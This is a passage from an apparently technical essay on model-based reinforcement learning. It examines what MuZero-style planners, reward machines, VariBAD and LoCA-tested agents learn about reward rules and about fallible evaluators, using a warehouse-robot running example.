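Adding policies and functions makes the condition stricter. If Π contains every policy and $\mathcal{V}$ every function, only an exact copy of the environment satisfies it. Setting $v$ to zero everywhere makes the operator return only the expected reward. Changing $v$ to 1 in a single state adds γ times the probability of reaching that state. Repeating this for each state and action determines every transition probability. If the state includes the direction of the shelf camera, for example, the model must correctly predict how often the cleaners knock the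 camera.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, proposed a weaker condition. A model is proper value equivalent if each policy in Π has the same value in the model as in the environment:

$$\tilde{v}_{\pi} = v_{\pi} \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi$$

They prove that if the state has two parts, $x$ and $y$, and all the values depend only on $x$, then $y$ can behave in any way in the model. In the warehouse, $y$ could indicate which device has failed, provided that a failed lens and a failed network reduce the rewards equally and for the same length of time.

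A model can get the timing of reward wrong and still have correct values. Suppose the robot makes the last delivery of its shift, the server logs +1 one step later, and the shift ends. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 0.9 when the gripper opens and 1 at the next step. A model that gives a reward of 0.9 as the gripper opens and ends the shift immediately has the correct value for the first state, and can also have the correct value for the second. But it leaves out the message travelling through the network. MuZero's step-by-step reward loss would penalise this model. In a simple maze, Grimm and colleagues sampled a proper value equivalent model with diagonal moves that the real maze did not allow. The errors cancelled out, so every policy still had its correct value.

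If Π contains every deterministic policy, the best policy in a model that is proper value equivalent for Π is also the best policy in the environment, so the model is still good enough for planning. This guarantee can fail if Π leaves out even one deterministic policy, because that policy may be the only optimal one and the model may give it the wrong value.

MuZero's loss covers much less than this. Grimm and colleagues show that a simplified version of it (with squared errors and an assumption about how value errors spread over states) is an upper bound, up to a constant, on the squared error in proper value equivalence for one policy, the agent's own. If a robot has only delivered parcels, its model can therefore reach the lowest possible loss whatever it predicts for cardboard. Grimm and colleagues also added a loss for the values of the agent's past policies, which slightly raised MuZero's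 median score across 57 Atari games.

Value equivalence assumes a state description is given, but the warehouse robot has only its history and must decide what to keep from it. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) cites work by Subramanian, Mahajan and colleagues that studies this problem using approximate information states. An approximate information state is a compressed history from which an agent can predict the next reward and the next compressed history nearly as well as it could from the full history.

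*Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) gives a version without probabilities. Let $\sigma(h)$ be the compressed history and $\sigma'$ its value one step later. Translated from costs into rewards, the condition is

$$d\Bigl(\{(r,\sigma') \text{ possible given } h,a\},\ \{(r,\sigma') \text{ possible given } \sigma(h),a\}\Bigr) \le \epsilon$$

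for every history and action. The distance $d$ is the largest gap between a member of either set and the nearest member of the other. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves that planning with such a compressed history causes only a bounded loss of performance.

In this version, the robot's compressed history can omit how often the network fails, because rewards of 0 and 1 are both possible whether the network loses 1% or 50% of messages. But it must include whether the network can fail at all. The condition on $\sigma'$ requires the compressed history to predict its own later values, so if a fault affects rewards only after ten steps, the compressed history must keep information about the fault until then. MuZero's original loss does not impose this condition.

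### From sufficient to necessary

These results describe models that are sufficient for planning, but they don't show that every successful agent contains one. An agent could succeed by habit. The robot in an all-brown warehouse, for example, could deliver every parcel correctly without predicting anything. Recent theorems identify conditions under which good performance does require a model.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives goals as instructions, such as "reach this state, then that one". They make several assumptions. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent observes the state completely. It can get from any state to any other, transition probabilities never change, and there are at least two actions. For every goal with up to $n$ stages, the agent succeeds with at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of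 the best possible probability. Anyone who can query the agent's policy can then calculate each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof uses choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose a parcel stays on the shelf in 90% of a robot's attempts. The researcher asks the robot to make 100 attempts and ensure either that at most $k$ parcels stay or that more than $k$ do. The robot's first action commits it to one of these goals. A competent robot chooses "more than $k$" when $k$ is 50 and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 99. The researcher can estimate the probability, about 0.9, from the value of $k$ at which the robot switches. With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error in this estimate is at most about 0.045.

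Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an optimal agent need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities if its goals concern only the immediate result of its first action. They also tested their method for recovering a model from the policy on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents achieved longer goals. For longer goals, the theorem shows that the policy contains information about the transition probabilities, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

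*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) weakens two of these assumptions. The agent may act at random, and it has to do well only on average over a set of goals. The paper also proves results for agents that observe only part of the state. In that setting, the agent achieves a goal by correctly predicting whether certain observations will follow a given sequence of actions. The paper measures the agent's regret, which is the fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible.

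One theorem concerns memory. Suppose the robot's latest camera image is the same in two situations, but earlier observations show that the network is working in one and down in the other. If it delivers a parcel, the probability of seeing a confirmation light is 0.9 in the first situation and 0.1 in the second. A robot whose memory is the same in both has to bet the same way in both. If it always bets on the light, its regret is zero in the first case and $1 - 0.1/0.9 \approx 0.89$ in the second, an average of 0.44. Betting at random also gives an average of 0.44. Nayebi's general bound is

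$$\text{average regret} \;\ge\; q \cdot \frac{2\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

where $q$ is how often the agent's memory merges two histories that call for opposite bets, and γ (not the discount factor here) is how far both probabilities are from one half. In the example, $q = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.4$, which gives 0.44 again. An agent with lower regret must remember something that distinguishes the two situations. A corollary applies the same reasoning to hidden regimes, such as a change in the rules of the environment that reverses the correct bet.

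The theorem does not require the agent to represent the probabilities themselves. An agent that always makes the best bet behaves identically whether the light comes on 80% or 95% of the time. To recover the probability, Nayebi offers the agent a choice between the bet and lotteries with various known odds, and observes where it switches. He also stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish things that its goals never test.

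Acting optimally for a single goal requires much less knowledge of the environment. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) prove that if all possible transition probabilities are equally likely a priori, an optimal deterministic policy for one reward function carries exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits about an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions. For 100 states and 4 actions, that is 200 bits, while a full description of the environment needs 39,600 separate probabilities.

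None of these three papers studies where reward comes from. Richens and Nayebi do not include a reward in the environment, and Harwood and colleagues take the reward function as given. Applying their theorems to the reward process is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one in principle, because cameras and networks are physical parts of the environment. The theorem of Richens and colleagues would apply to them if the state included them and the robot could achieve long sequences of goals that involved them. But a planner like MuZero trains on one reward, and a real robot can't observe the whole state of a server.

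Nayebi's setting is closer to the warehouse. If the robot's observations include the log, a test can be a bet on whether the next entry will be +1. A robot that does well on such tests must distinguish histories in which +1 is likely from those in which it is unlikely, including when a fault in the evaluator or channel is the reason. It still needn't distinguish warehouse A from warehouse B, because every bet has the same odds in both. Richens and colleagues describe a similar gap in what their theorem recovers. If two variables change together within a state, almost any transition probabilities are compatible with either one causing the other. The robot has even less need to represent the designer's purpose, unless some test depends on how the engineers will change the program.

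### What MuZero's trained models contain

These results describe what a model needs to reach the lowest loss or to perform well over many goals, but an actual network may learn less. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The agents could observe the full state, and nothing in the environments was random.

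He and colleagues started from states that the agents had visited, chose a sequence of actions, and compared the discounted rewards that the model predicted with those that the environment paid:

$$\text{error} = \left|\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k \hat{r}_{t+k}\right|$$

They call this a value error, but it measures how well the model predicts reward over $H$ steps and contains no output from the value predictor.

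The errors were close to zero for one or two steps but grew steadily with the horizon, even though the longest horizons (ten steps, or five in Breakout) were no longer than the unrolls used in training and the agent's own behaviour policy chose the actions. MuZero's models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected their data.

He and colleagues next tested the model on every possible action sequence of eight steps in Cart Pole and four in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the larger the model's error on it. They also used models from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy at another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage, and early models in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. This was less clear in Breakout, possibly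 because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

To see how much the models could contribute to planning, they removed MuZero's other sources of guidance. They replaced the value predictor with random play inside the model, and the policy network's suggestions (the policy prior) with equal probabilities for all actions. Without the prior, search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but much less well than the same search with a perfect simulator. With the prior restored, search improved on the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. The prior had steered the search towards familiar actions, for which the model made smaller errors.

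A warehouse robot trained this way might therefore predict the reward for its usual deliveries accurately and be badly wrong about cardboard. It could predict +1 where the camera program would give 0, or the reverse. The policy prior would usually keep the search away from cardboard, so the error might never show in the robot's behaviour. He and colleagues caution that models with additional training targets, such as reconstruction or consistency between latent states, may generalise better.

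MuZero's latent states show that it can nevertheless learn a good deal from reward alone. In *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021), the agents had to drive an underpowered car up a hill. The true state consists of the car's position and velocity, and the latent state had only four numbers. Plotted in three dimensions, the latent states formed a curved and stretched but recognisable copy of the grid of positions and velocities, although MuZero had no training target for this grid. MuZero also placed states with very different values far apart, even when their positions and velocities were similar.

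This is consistent with value equivalence. A network needs both position and velocity to predict value, because both affect how soon the car reaches the top. The result doesn't show that MuZero would also represent facts that don't affect reward. The researchers also found that, during a successful drive, the latent states MuZero encoded from new observations passed through a different region of the latent space from those it predicted by unrolling from the first state. A researcher who found a representation of a broken camera in the encoded states therefore could not assume that the unrolled states, which the search uses, contain the same information in the same form.

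In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined the unrolled states directly. They trained MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, together with a decoder that turned latent states back into images. The decoded Go and Gomoku boards stayed accurate for a few unrolled steps and then became blurry. The Atari images were worse. The ball was missing in Breakout, the ghosts were indistinct in Ms. Pacman, and the on-screen score tended to blur after unrolling in all three games.

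The on-screen score shows the rewards so far. Future rewards in these games do not depend on that display, so MuZero's own loss does not require the model to preserve it. The decoder's loss included the score, but only as a few pixels. The decoder's errors also shaped these models' latent states, and the Atari models had a consistency loss as well, so they are not plain MuZero, although the decoder made little overall difference to playing strength.

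Guei and colleagues also found that MuZero can play well despite its inaccurate model partly because search averages many predictions. In Go, some of the unrolled values were too high and others too low, so their average had a much smaller error than the individual values. In Gomoku, the search often continued past the end of the game into positions that can't exist, but predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps after the end. Larger searches made MuZero stronger at Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

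Averaging over simulations removes only errors that cancel. If the model does not represent the camera's colour test and predicts a reward of 0.8 for every white parcel, the error has the same sign each time the search simulates delivering one, so more simulations will not reduce it.

In the Atari results, reward errors generally grew as the model unrolled further. In Pong they rose in periodic spikes because the model predicted points at slightly the wrong moment. But in all the environments these three groups used, a program computes reward from the state by one fixed rule and delivers it without error. A model that represented the program as a separate source of reward would have predicted the same numbers as one that represented only the events that earn points. To tell these models apart, researchers would need an environment in which the rule, the evaluator or the channel changes while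 the rest of the task stays the same.

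## Rewards that follow hidden or changing rules

A model gains more from representing the reward rule when the rule varies and the current observation does not show which version applies.

### Red parcels and blue parcels

Suppose the warehouse handles only red and blue parcels. At the start of each shift, the server picks one colour at random, with equal chance. It gives +1 for each parcel of that colour and 0 for each of the other. The robot delivers ten parcels per shift and observes their colours and its rewards, but not the server's choice. The order in which the parcels arrive does not depend on that choice.

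Over many shifts, red and blue parcels each earn +1 half the time. A predictor that ignores the rule can do no better than give +1 a probability of one half on every delivery. Its loss is $-\log_2 0.5 = 1$ bit per delivery, or 10 bits per shift.

A better predictor keeps a belief state, which is a probability distribution over hidden facts given everything observed so far. Here the belief state is a single number $b$, the probability that the server is rewarding red. It starts at 0.5, so the first delivery still costs 1 bit. If that parcel is red and earns +1, $b$ becomes 1, and the other nine rewards are certain:

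$$\underbrace{1}_{\text{first delivery}} + \underbrace{9 \times 0}_{\text{the rest}} = 1 \text{ bit per shift}$$

No predictor can do better on average, because the first reward is as random as a coin toss. Tracking the rule therefore improves prediction by 9 bits per shift. With squared error, the total loss falls from 2.5 to 0.25.

The advantage depends on how long each rule lasts. It would be zero with one delivery per shift. If the server instead reconsidered its choice before every delivery after the first, and switched colours one time in ten, the latest reward would predict the next with 90% confidence. Tracking would take 1 + 9 × 0.47 ≈ 5.2 bits per shift, still much less than 10.

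A predictor can get the same result without representing a rule as such. It could just remember the first parcel's colour and reward, then predict the same reward for that colour and the opposite reward for the other:

| First delivery | Prediction for red | Prediction for blue |
|---|---|---|
| Red, +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Blue, 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Red, 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Blue, +1 | 0 | +1 |

A network could store these four cases separately, or it could merge the top two and merge the bottom two, leaving one bit that means "red earns" or "blue earns". Both networks have a loss of 1 bit per shift. To reach the minimum, a model needs some summary of the past that distinguishes the top two rows from the bottom two. It does not need a concept of a server that made a choice, or of a person who programmed it to do so. Knowing the owner's reasons for the scheme would not help either, because they give no information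 about the reward beyond what the rule already gives.

The model must also be able to compute the summary from its inputs. In Atari, MuZero's representation function $h$ receives only recent images and actions, not the recorded rewards. A robot with these inputs could infer the rule only if its images showed the reward, for example through a confirmation light, and the last delivery was recent enough to fall within them. Otherwise, training could not teach the model to track the rule, even though tracking it would reduce the loss.

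### Rewards that depend on history

In the parcel example, history matters because it reveals a choice that the server has already made. A reward rule can also refer to history directly. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe such rules as small automata. A reward machine has a finite set of states $U$, a start state $u_0$ and possibly some terminal states. Whenever something relevant happens, the machine moves to a new state and outputs a reward:

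$$u' = \delta_u(u, \text{events}), \qquad r = \delta_r(u, \text{events})$$

(In the general version, $\delta_r$ returns a whole reward function, which can also depend on the agent's state and action.) One of their examples is a robot in a small grid of offices that has to fetch coffee and bring it to an office without stepping on any decorations:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
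| $u_0$: no coffee yet | Reaches the coffee | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | Steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| $u_0$ | Anything else, including the office | $u_0$ | 0 |
| $u_1$: has coffee | Reaches the office | End | 1 |
| $u_1$ | Steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| $u_1$ | Anything else | $u_1$ | 0 |

The reward for entering the office depends on both the robot's position and the machine state, so it is Markovian over $S \times U$ but not over $S$. A model that predicts this reward perfectly must therefore carry the equivalent of one bit recording whether the robot has picked up coffee.

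An ordinary reward rule, which does not depend on the past, is a reward machine with one state. Because a reward machine has a finite number of states, it cannot keep an unlimited count. For example, no reward machine could express the rule if the warehouse server gave reward only when the robot had delivered equal numbers of red and blue parcels since it was installed.

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested whether agents learn faster when they can use the machine's structure. Every agent in their experiments received the current machine state as an input, so all of them had the memory they needed. The baseline treated this input like any other part of the state. Another method, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), also used the machine's transitions and rewards. After each step, it calculated the reward and next machine state that would have followed from every possible machine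 state, and learned from all of these cases. When the robot reached the office without coffee, the baseline learned only that this earned nothing, while CRM also learned that arriving with coffee would have earned 1.

In the office grid, the agents had to learn four tasks, and Toro Icarte and colleagues ran each method 60 times. CRM quickly learned to solve all four optimally, well ahead of the baseline. The gap was much larger in a Minecraft-like world with ten crafting tasks, where rewards are rarer. A simulated running robot earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points, and with CRM it averaged nine laps per episode by the end of training.

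CRM did not help much when the running robot had to pass a chain of points and received a reward of 1,000 only at the last one. Treating a step as if the machine were in a different state rarely produced a reward, and the results were unreliable. A method that learned a separate policy for each stage did best on this task, but it often settled on worse solutions on other tasks because it learned each policy without accounting for later stages.

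These experiments show that information about the rule can greatly speed up learning. The researchers wrote the machines by hand, and the agents learned values without learning a model of the environment, so the results are not evidence that reward prediction produces such information.

Another problem with learning a machine from experience is that several machines can fit the same rewards. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) illustrates this with the cookie domain, which has three rooms connected by a hallway. Pressing a button in the yellow room makes a cookie appear at random in the red or blue room, and eating it earns a reward of 1 (*Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, 2020). The agent sees only the room it is in.

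*Learning Reward Machines* gives three machines that define the same reward signal, 1 for eating a cookie and 0 otherwise, but have different states and transitions. A one-state machine is enough to calculate each reward as it happens. But to predict where the next reward will be, the agent has to remember whether it has pressed the button and which rooms it has checked since. If it has found the blue room empty, the cookie must be in the red one. One of the three keeps enough of this history to make the problem Markovian.

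A model without memory perfectly predicts the reward for eating a cookie that is in view. In the hallway, though, it gives the red room the same value whether or not the agent has found the blue room empty. A planner's model is trained to remember this information only by predictions further ahead, such as the value targets in a value loss, and not by the reward loss.

### Learning across many reward rules

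In the parcel example, a network trained on many shifts could learn that the rule changes from shift to shift and that one delivery reveals it. This kind of training is an example of meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from many tasks how to adapt to a new one.

Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, gave such an agent an explicit variable for the task. In their set-up, each task has its own reward function, transition function or both, and the agent is not told which task it faces. A recurrent network, the encoder, reads the states, actions and rewards so far, written $\tau_{:t}$. It outputs a distribution $q(m \mid \tau_{:t})$ over a short vector $m$ that stands for the task. A second network, the decoder, uses $m$ to predict rewards and next states. Training maximises

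$$\mathbb{E}_{q(m \mid \tau_{:t})}\bigl[\log p(\tau_{:H} \mid m)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(m \mid \tau_{:t}) \,\|\, q(m \mid \tau_{:t-1})\bigr)$$

for many different times $t$. The first term rewards accurate predictions over the agent's whole time in the task, up to $H$, including what has not happened yet at time $t$. The second measures how far the distribution over $m$ has moved since the previous step, and discourages moves that do not improve the predictions enough.

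For the red and blue parcels, if $m$ contains no information about the rule after the first delivery, the decoder will lose 1 bit on each of the nine remaining deliveries. Encoding the rule prevents this 9-bit loss and, in the ideal case, adds only 1 bit to the second term when $m$ moves from "either rule" to "red earns".

VariBAD's policy receives the current state and the distribution over $m$. Zintgraf and colleagues found that the encoder usually did not need to learn from the policy's performance, so in their experiments they trained it only through prediction. The encoder therefore learns whatever $m$ represents about the reward rule by learning to predict.

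They examined this in a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal. The agent earned +1 at the goal and −0.1 elsewhere, and had several episodes of 15 steps to find the goal and return to it. Only the goal's position differed between tasks. At each step, they used the decoder to calculate each cell's probability of reward. In a representative run, this probability fell to zero for cells the agent had visited without finding the goal and stayed above zero for the others. Once the agent reached the goal, the variance of $m$ dropped close to zero and its mean settled on one value.

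This is good evidence that $m$ encodes the part of the reward rule that varies between tasks. Everything else was the same, so the decoder could not have predicted different goals without it. But $m$ represents a goal's location, and the task did not require $m$ to represent how the environment chose that location.

The agent also used the variable to search the remaining cells systematically, much as an ideal agent would. By the third episode it performed as well as a policy that had the goal's position from the start. Posterior sampling, an alternative that guesses a goal, goes straight there and then guesses again, needed six episodes.

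An ideal agent treats its belief state as part of the state, so it can plan actions for the information they will provide. Suppose the warehouse robot can choose which colour to deliver. Its first delivery has an expected reward of 0.5 but reveals which colour earns the reward. The robot can then choose that colour every time, for an expected total of 9.5 (without discounting). A search that never updates $b$ in its simulated futures would give an expected total of only 5.

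MuZero's search has trouble with this because $g$ is deterministic, so an imagined delivery cannot lead to one latent state if it earns +1 and another if it earns 0. The value predictor could still learn from experience that a shift usually earns about 9.5. Zintgraf and colleagues avoid the problem by training a policy instead of planning. They do not use the decoder after training, though they suggest that later work could use it for planning.

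An agent can also behave well without a prediction loss. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes VariBAD as an extension of memory-based methods such as RL². RL² is a recurrent policy that also receives past actions and rewards, but it has no decoder. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that an agent can learn to infer the task solely through training its policy and value predictor. In Zintgraf and colleagues' simulated running tasks, VariBAD and RL² were the only methods that adapted within a single episode. RL² learned more slowly and less stably than VariBAD, and did worse on the task where the agent had to work out whether to run forwards or backwards.

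VariBAD assumes that the rule stays fixed within each task and that new tasks resemble the ones it was trained on. Zintgraf and colleagues expect its inferences to be wrong if either assumption fails. For example, a robot trained on rewards for red and blue parcels would have no basis for predicting that the server might start rewarding heavy ones.

### Predicting reward from a stated goal

Some agents receive a description of the goal and don't have to infer it from past rewards, but they must still work out how close the current situation is to that goal. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether writing out the state and goal explicitly helps with this. Their benchmark contains 2,454 sequences of actions and observations from five text-based environments, including household chores, online shopping and stacking blocks. The correct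 reward rises from 0 to 1 as an expert completes the task, and stays at 0 for sequences of random actions.

The paper's own method, StateFactory, uses a language model to turn each observation into a list of objects with attributes, such as a mug whose location is the table. It does the same for the goal, where the mug's location might be the cabinet, and updates both lists at every step. The predicted reward is the average similarity between the two lists. The main alternative was to give a language model the goal and the history and ask it directly for a reward between 0 and 1.

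Shen and colleagues score the predictions by how well they correlate with the correct rewards:

$$D = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1 - \rho}$$

Here ρ is the correlation, so the error $D$ is 0 for perfect correlation and about 0.71 for none.

| Method | Household chores | Blocks | Text adventure | All five environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateFactory | 0.285 | 0.427 | 0.201 | 0.297 |
| Best direct prompting | 0.366 | 0.363 | 0.115 | 0.322 |
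| Trained on household chores only | 0.212 | 0.596 | 0.414 | 0.476 |
| Trained on all five | 0.178 | 0.489 | 0.177 | 0.282 |

Explicit lists gave better predictions than direct prompting overall, but worse ones for blocks and text adventures. The comparison is not entirely clean, because Shen and colleagues read the directly prompted models' reasoning and found that the models often tracked the state and the goal in their own words.

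Variants of StateFactory provide the clearest evidence that explicit structure helps. The error was 0.57 with raw observations, 0.43 with a text summary of the state, 0.35 with separate objects, and 0.30 with separate objects and attributes. When a single description combines an object's attributes, as in "blue mug on the table", the colour can hide a change of location.

A small language model trained on all five environments had the lowest overall error without producing any explicit state or goal. For models trained on only one environment, error increased by an average of 138% in the others. Explicit structure seems to matter little when the training data cover the environments where a model will make predictions. It helps more in unfamiliar environments, where surface patterns from training no longer indicate progress.

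When an agent used StateFactory's predictions to rank its options in household chores, its success rate also rose, from 34% to 56%. But the benchmark gives every model the goal in words, so it does not test whether a model can discover a hidden reward rule.

### When one reward changes

The red and blue rule changes every shift, so a network can learn to expect changes. Adapting to a change is harder for a planner that has trained on only one rule. Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) tests this case. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) reports that Van Seijen and colleagues introduced the test in 2020 and found that MuZero failed it. The 2022 paper simplifies the test and applies it to more planners.

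A LoCA environment has two places that give reward, T1 and T2. Around T1 is a zone that the agent can enter but not leave until the episode ends. Training has three phases, and nothing tells the agent when a new one begins:

| Phase | Where training episodes start | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anywhere | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | Only in the zone around T1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Anywhere | 1 | 2 |

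Researchers evaluate the agent from starting points throughout the environment. To do well in phase 2, it has to head for T2 from most of them, although its recent experience comes only from around T1.

A planner with an accurate model can do this by changing only its predicted reward at T1. Suppose the agent can reach T1 on its fifth step or T2 on its seventh, with γ = 0.9. In phase 1, going to T1 is worth 4 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 2.62 and going to T2 is worth 2 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 1.06. Once the model predicts a reward of 1 at T1, going there is worth only 0.66, and the search should choose T2. A model-free agent instead has to revise its values or policy for places it no longer visits.

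Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet, which searches before each action, and DreamerV2, the predecessor of the Dreamer version described earlier. Both planners learned from images to control a two-jointed arm that earned reward by holding its tip over one of two targets, but neither adapted in phase 2.

The researchers traced the failure to the replay buffer, which stores the past experience that these agents use to train their models. When they kept all the old experience, DreamerV2 was still predicting too much reward at T1 at the end of phase 3, because much of its training data came from phase 1. When they instead emptied the buffer at the start of each phase and refilled it with 50 episodes of random behaviour, DreamerV2 learned the new reward at T1 but lost its correct predictions for the rest of the environment. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned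 from old data as it trains on new data.

A short calculation shows why old data cause such errors. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the T1 records in the buffer come from phase 1. If the model cannot distinguish old records from new ones, the prediction with the lowest squared error is their average:

$$\hat{r}(\text{T1}) = 4f + 1(1-f) = 1 + 3f$$

In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues repeated the experiment with a large buffer and found that DreamerV2 predicted about 2.5 at T1. An even mix of old and new records would produce the same number. A model trained on such a mix averages over two rules that never apply at the same time, like the predictor that gives every red parcel a probability of one half.

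### Repairing the training data

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed the buffer to drop the oldest record near each new one, whereas an ordinary buffer, when full, drops its oldest records from anywhere in the environment. They measured nearness with a separate network, trained on early random exploration to give similar codes to situations one action apart. In phase 2, new records from around T1 replaced old ones from the same area, and records from the rest of the environment stayed.

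For PlaNet and DreamerV2, which train on sequences, the researchers kept the old images and actions but left the outdated rewards out of the reward loss. Both agents then came close to optimal performance in phase 2. DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 1 at T1 and kept accurate predictions elsewhere. With a small ordinary buffer, it had also predicted about 1 at T1 but had forgotten the reward at T2.

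Local forgetting also needed far less data. In a task with an underpowered car on a hill, a simpler planner adapted with about 30,000 records in the new buffer, but failed with the best ordinary buffer, which held 4.5 million. In a small grid world, planners with large ordinary buffers came close to optimal early in phase 2 and then got worse again. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues attribute the temporary improvement to a brief period when new records from T1 already outnumbered old ones and the buffer still held enough records from everywhere else.

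Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divided the model as well as the data. Their agent groups situations by reward during early exploration. In every run it found three groups, corresponding to T1, T2 and everywhere else. In the version that uses fewer resources, the groups share most of one network, but each has its own reward predictor and its own list of records.

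A separate classifier checks whether each new reward fits what the agent has seen so far. When the reward at T1 suddenly becomes 1, the classifier flags it as anomalous, and the agent clears the records for that group and retrains only the T1 reward predictor. The rest of the model stays frozen, so the agent cannot forget the reward at T2.

Agents with partial models adapted much faster than agents with local forgetting. Alver and colleagues found a similar pattern in harder versions of the test, in which rewards varied randomly around their averages and the zone around T1 became slippery in phase 2. The more efficient version used about as much memory and time as an ordinary agent.

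### What a failure to adapt shows

The repairs make it likely that PlaNet and DreamerV2 had some representation of the reward rule, if "rule" just means which places earn how much, even though the first LoCA results could suggest otherwise. Once local forgetting stopped outdated records from interfering, DreamerV2 learned the correct rewards for both targets and planned well with them.

An agent can fail even when its model contains the right rewards. Wan and colleagues tested simple planners in a grid world, using tables instead of neural networks so that learning about one place could not alter what had been learned about another. One planner updated the value of a randomly chosen place at each step. Another learned the same kind of model but updated only the value of its current location. The two performed about equally well in phase 1, but only the first adapted in phase 2. The second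 failed because the values of distant places never changed, even though its model would have contained the new reward at T1 and the old one at T2. Wan and colleagues think a similar weakness explains part of MuZero's failure, because MuZero computes value targets only for situations the agent has visited.

A third planner predicted two steps ahead instead of one, and it failed for a different reason. The outcome after two steps depends on the agent's second action, so outside the zone the planner's model still predicted outcomes under the policy from phase 1.

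The repaired agents still cannot remember more than one reward rule and predict which one applies, as a predictor in the red and blue warehouse must. Local forgetting replaces the old reward at T1 with the new one and keeps no record that both have occurred. If the reward at T1 returned to 4, the agent would have to relearn it from new records. The classifier of Alver and colleagues detects that a reward has changed, but the researchers added it to the agent themselves, and it triggers retraining instead of predicting which rule now applies.

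The reward in LoCA changes once, so representing possible changes would not have lowered a model's loss during phase 1. VariBAD's network trained on many rules and learned to identify the current one from a few observations. These results may therefore differ more because of the training data than because of what planners can represent.

Two changes to LoCA would help show whether an agent fails because it doesn't represent the rule or because of interference in training. First, T1's reward could alternate between 4 and 1 many times. An agent that had learned the two rules could revise its prediction after a single visit, while an agent that only overwrote old rewards would need about as much retraining each time. Second, T1 and T2 could swap rewards repeatedly. An agent that represented the swap could observe the new reward at T1 and immediately change its prediction for T2, just as the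 reward for a red parcel reveals what a blue one will earn. Local forgetting would do badly here because it would keep the old T2 records, which the swap had made wrong.

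## Rewards given by people and other fallible evaluators

An evaluator can make mistakes in applying a reward rule even when the rule stays the same. The log then contains both mistaken and correct rewards, and the agent's model trains on both. Representing the evaluator improves the model's predictions if the mistakes follow a pattern that the agent can detect.

### Errors with and without a pattern

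Suppose the warehouse robot delivers every parcel correctly, but in 10% of cases a box stands between the camera and the shelf. The camera program then finds no parcel, and the log shows 0. A model that contains nothing about the box does best by predicting +1 with probability 0.9 every time. Its expected loss is

$$0.9 \times (-\log_2 0.9) + 0.1 \times (-\log_2 0.1) \approx 0.47 \text{ bits per delivery}$$

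A model that represents whether the box blocks the view can predict 0 when it does and +1 otherwise. Its loss is zero, so its predictive advantage is the full 0.47 bits. Representing the reward rule wouldn't help, because every delivery in these data satisfies the rule.

If the network instead drops one message in ten at random, as in warehouse A, the prediction loss stays at 0.47 bits even if the model represents every cable in the building.

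Many real errors lie between these cases. If the robot notices the box in half of the blocked deliveries, it can predict the 0 with certainty in 5% of all deliveries. About one in nineteen of the remaining 95% still earns a 0, so the expected loss in this group is 0.30 bits per delivery. The average loss over all deliveries is 0.95 × 0.30 ≈ 0.28 bits, which is 0.19 bits less than if the robot noticed none of the boxes.

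The same evaluator mistakes can be systematic for one agent and random for another. If a human supervisor stops looking carefully towards the end of each shift, a robot with a clock can predict more of the supervisor's errors than a robot without one.

### What the camera can see

A model can predict the blocked deliveries without representing a camera. If the camera never moves and people always leave the box in the same place, the feature "box in this spot" predicts every 0 in the log. The feature is a correlate of the evaluator's error, just as "white parcels earn nothing" was a correlate of the colour test, and it would fail as soon as someone moved the camera.

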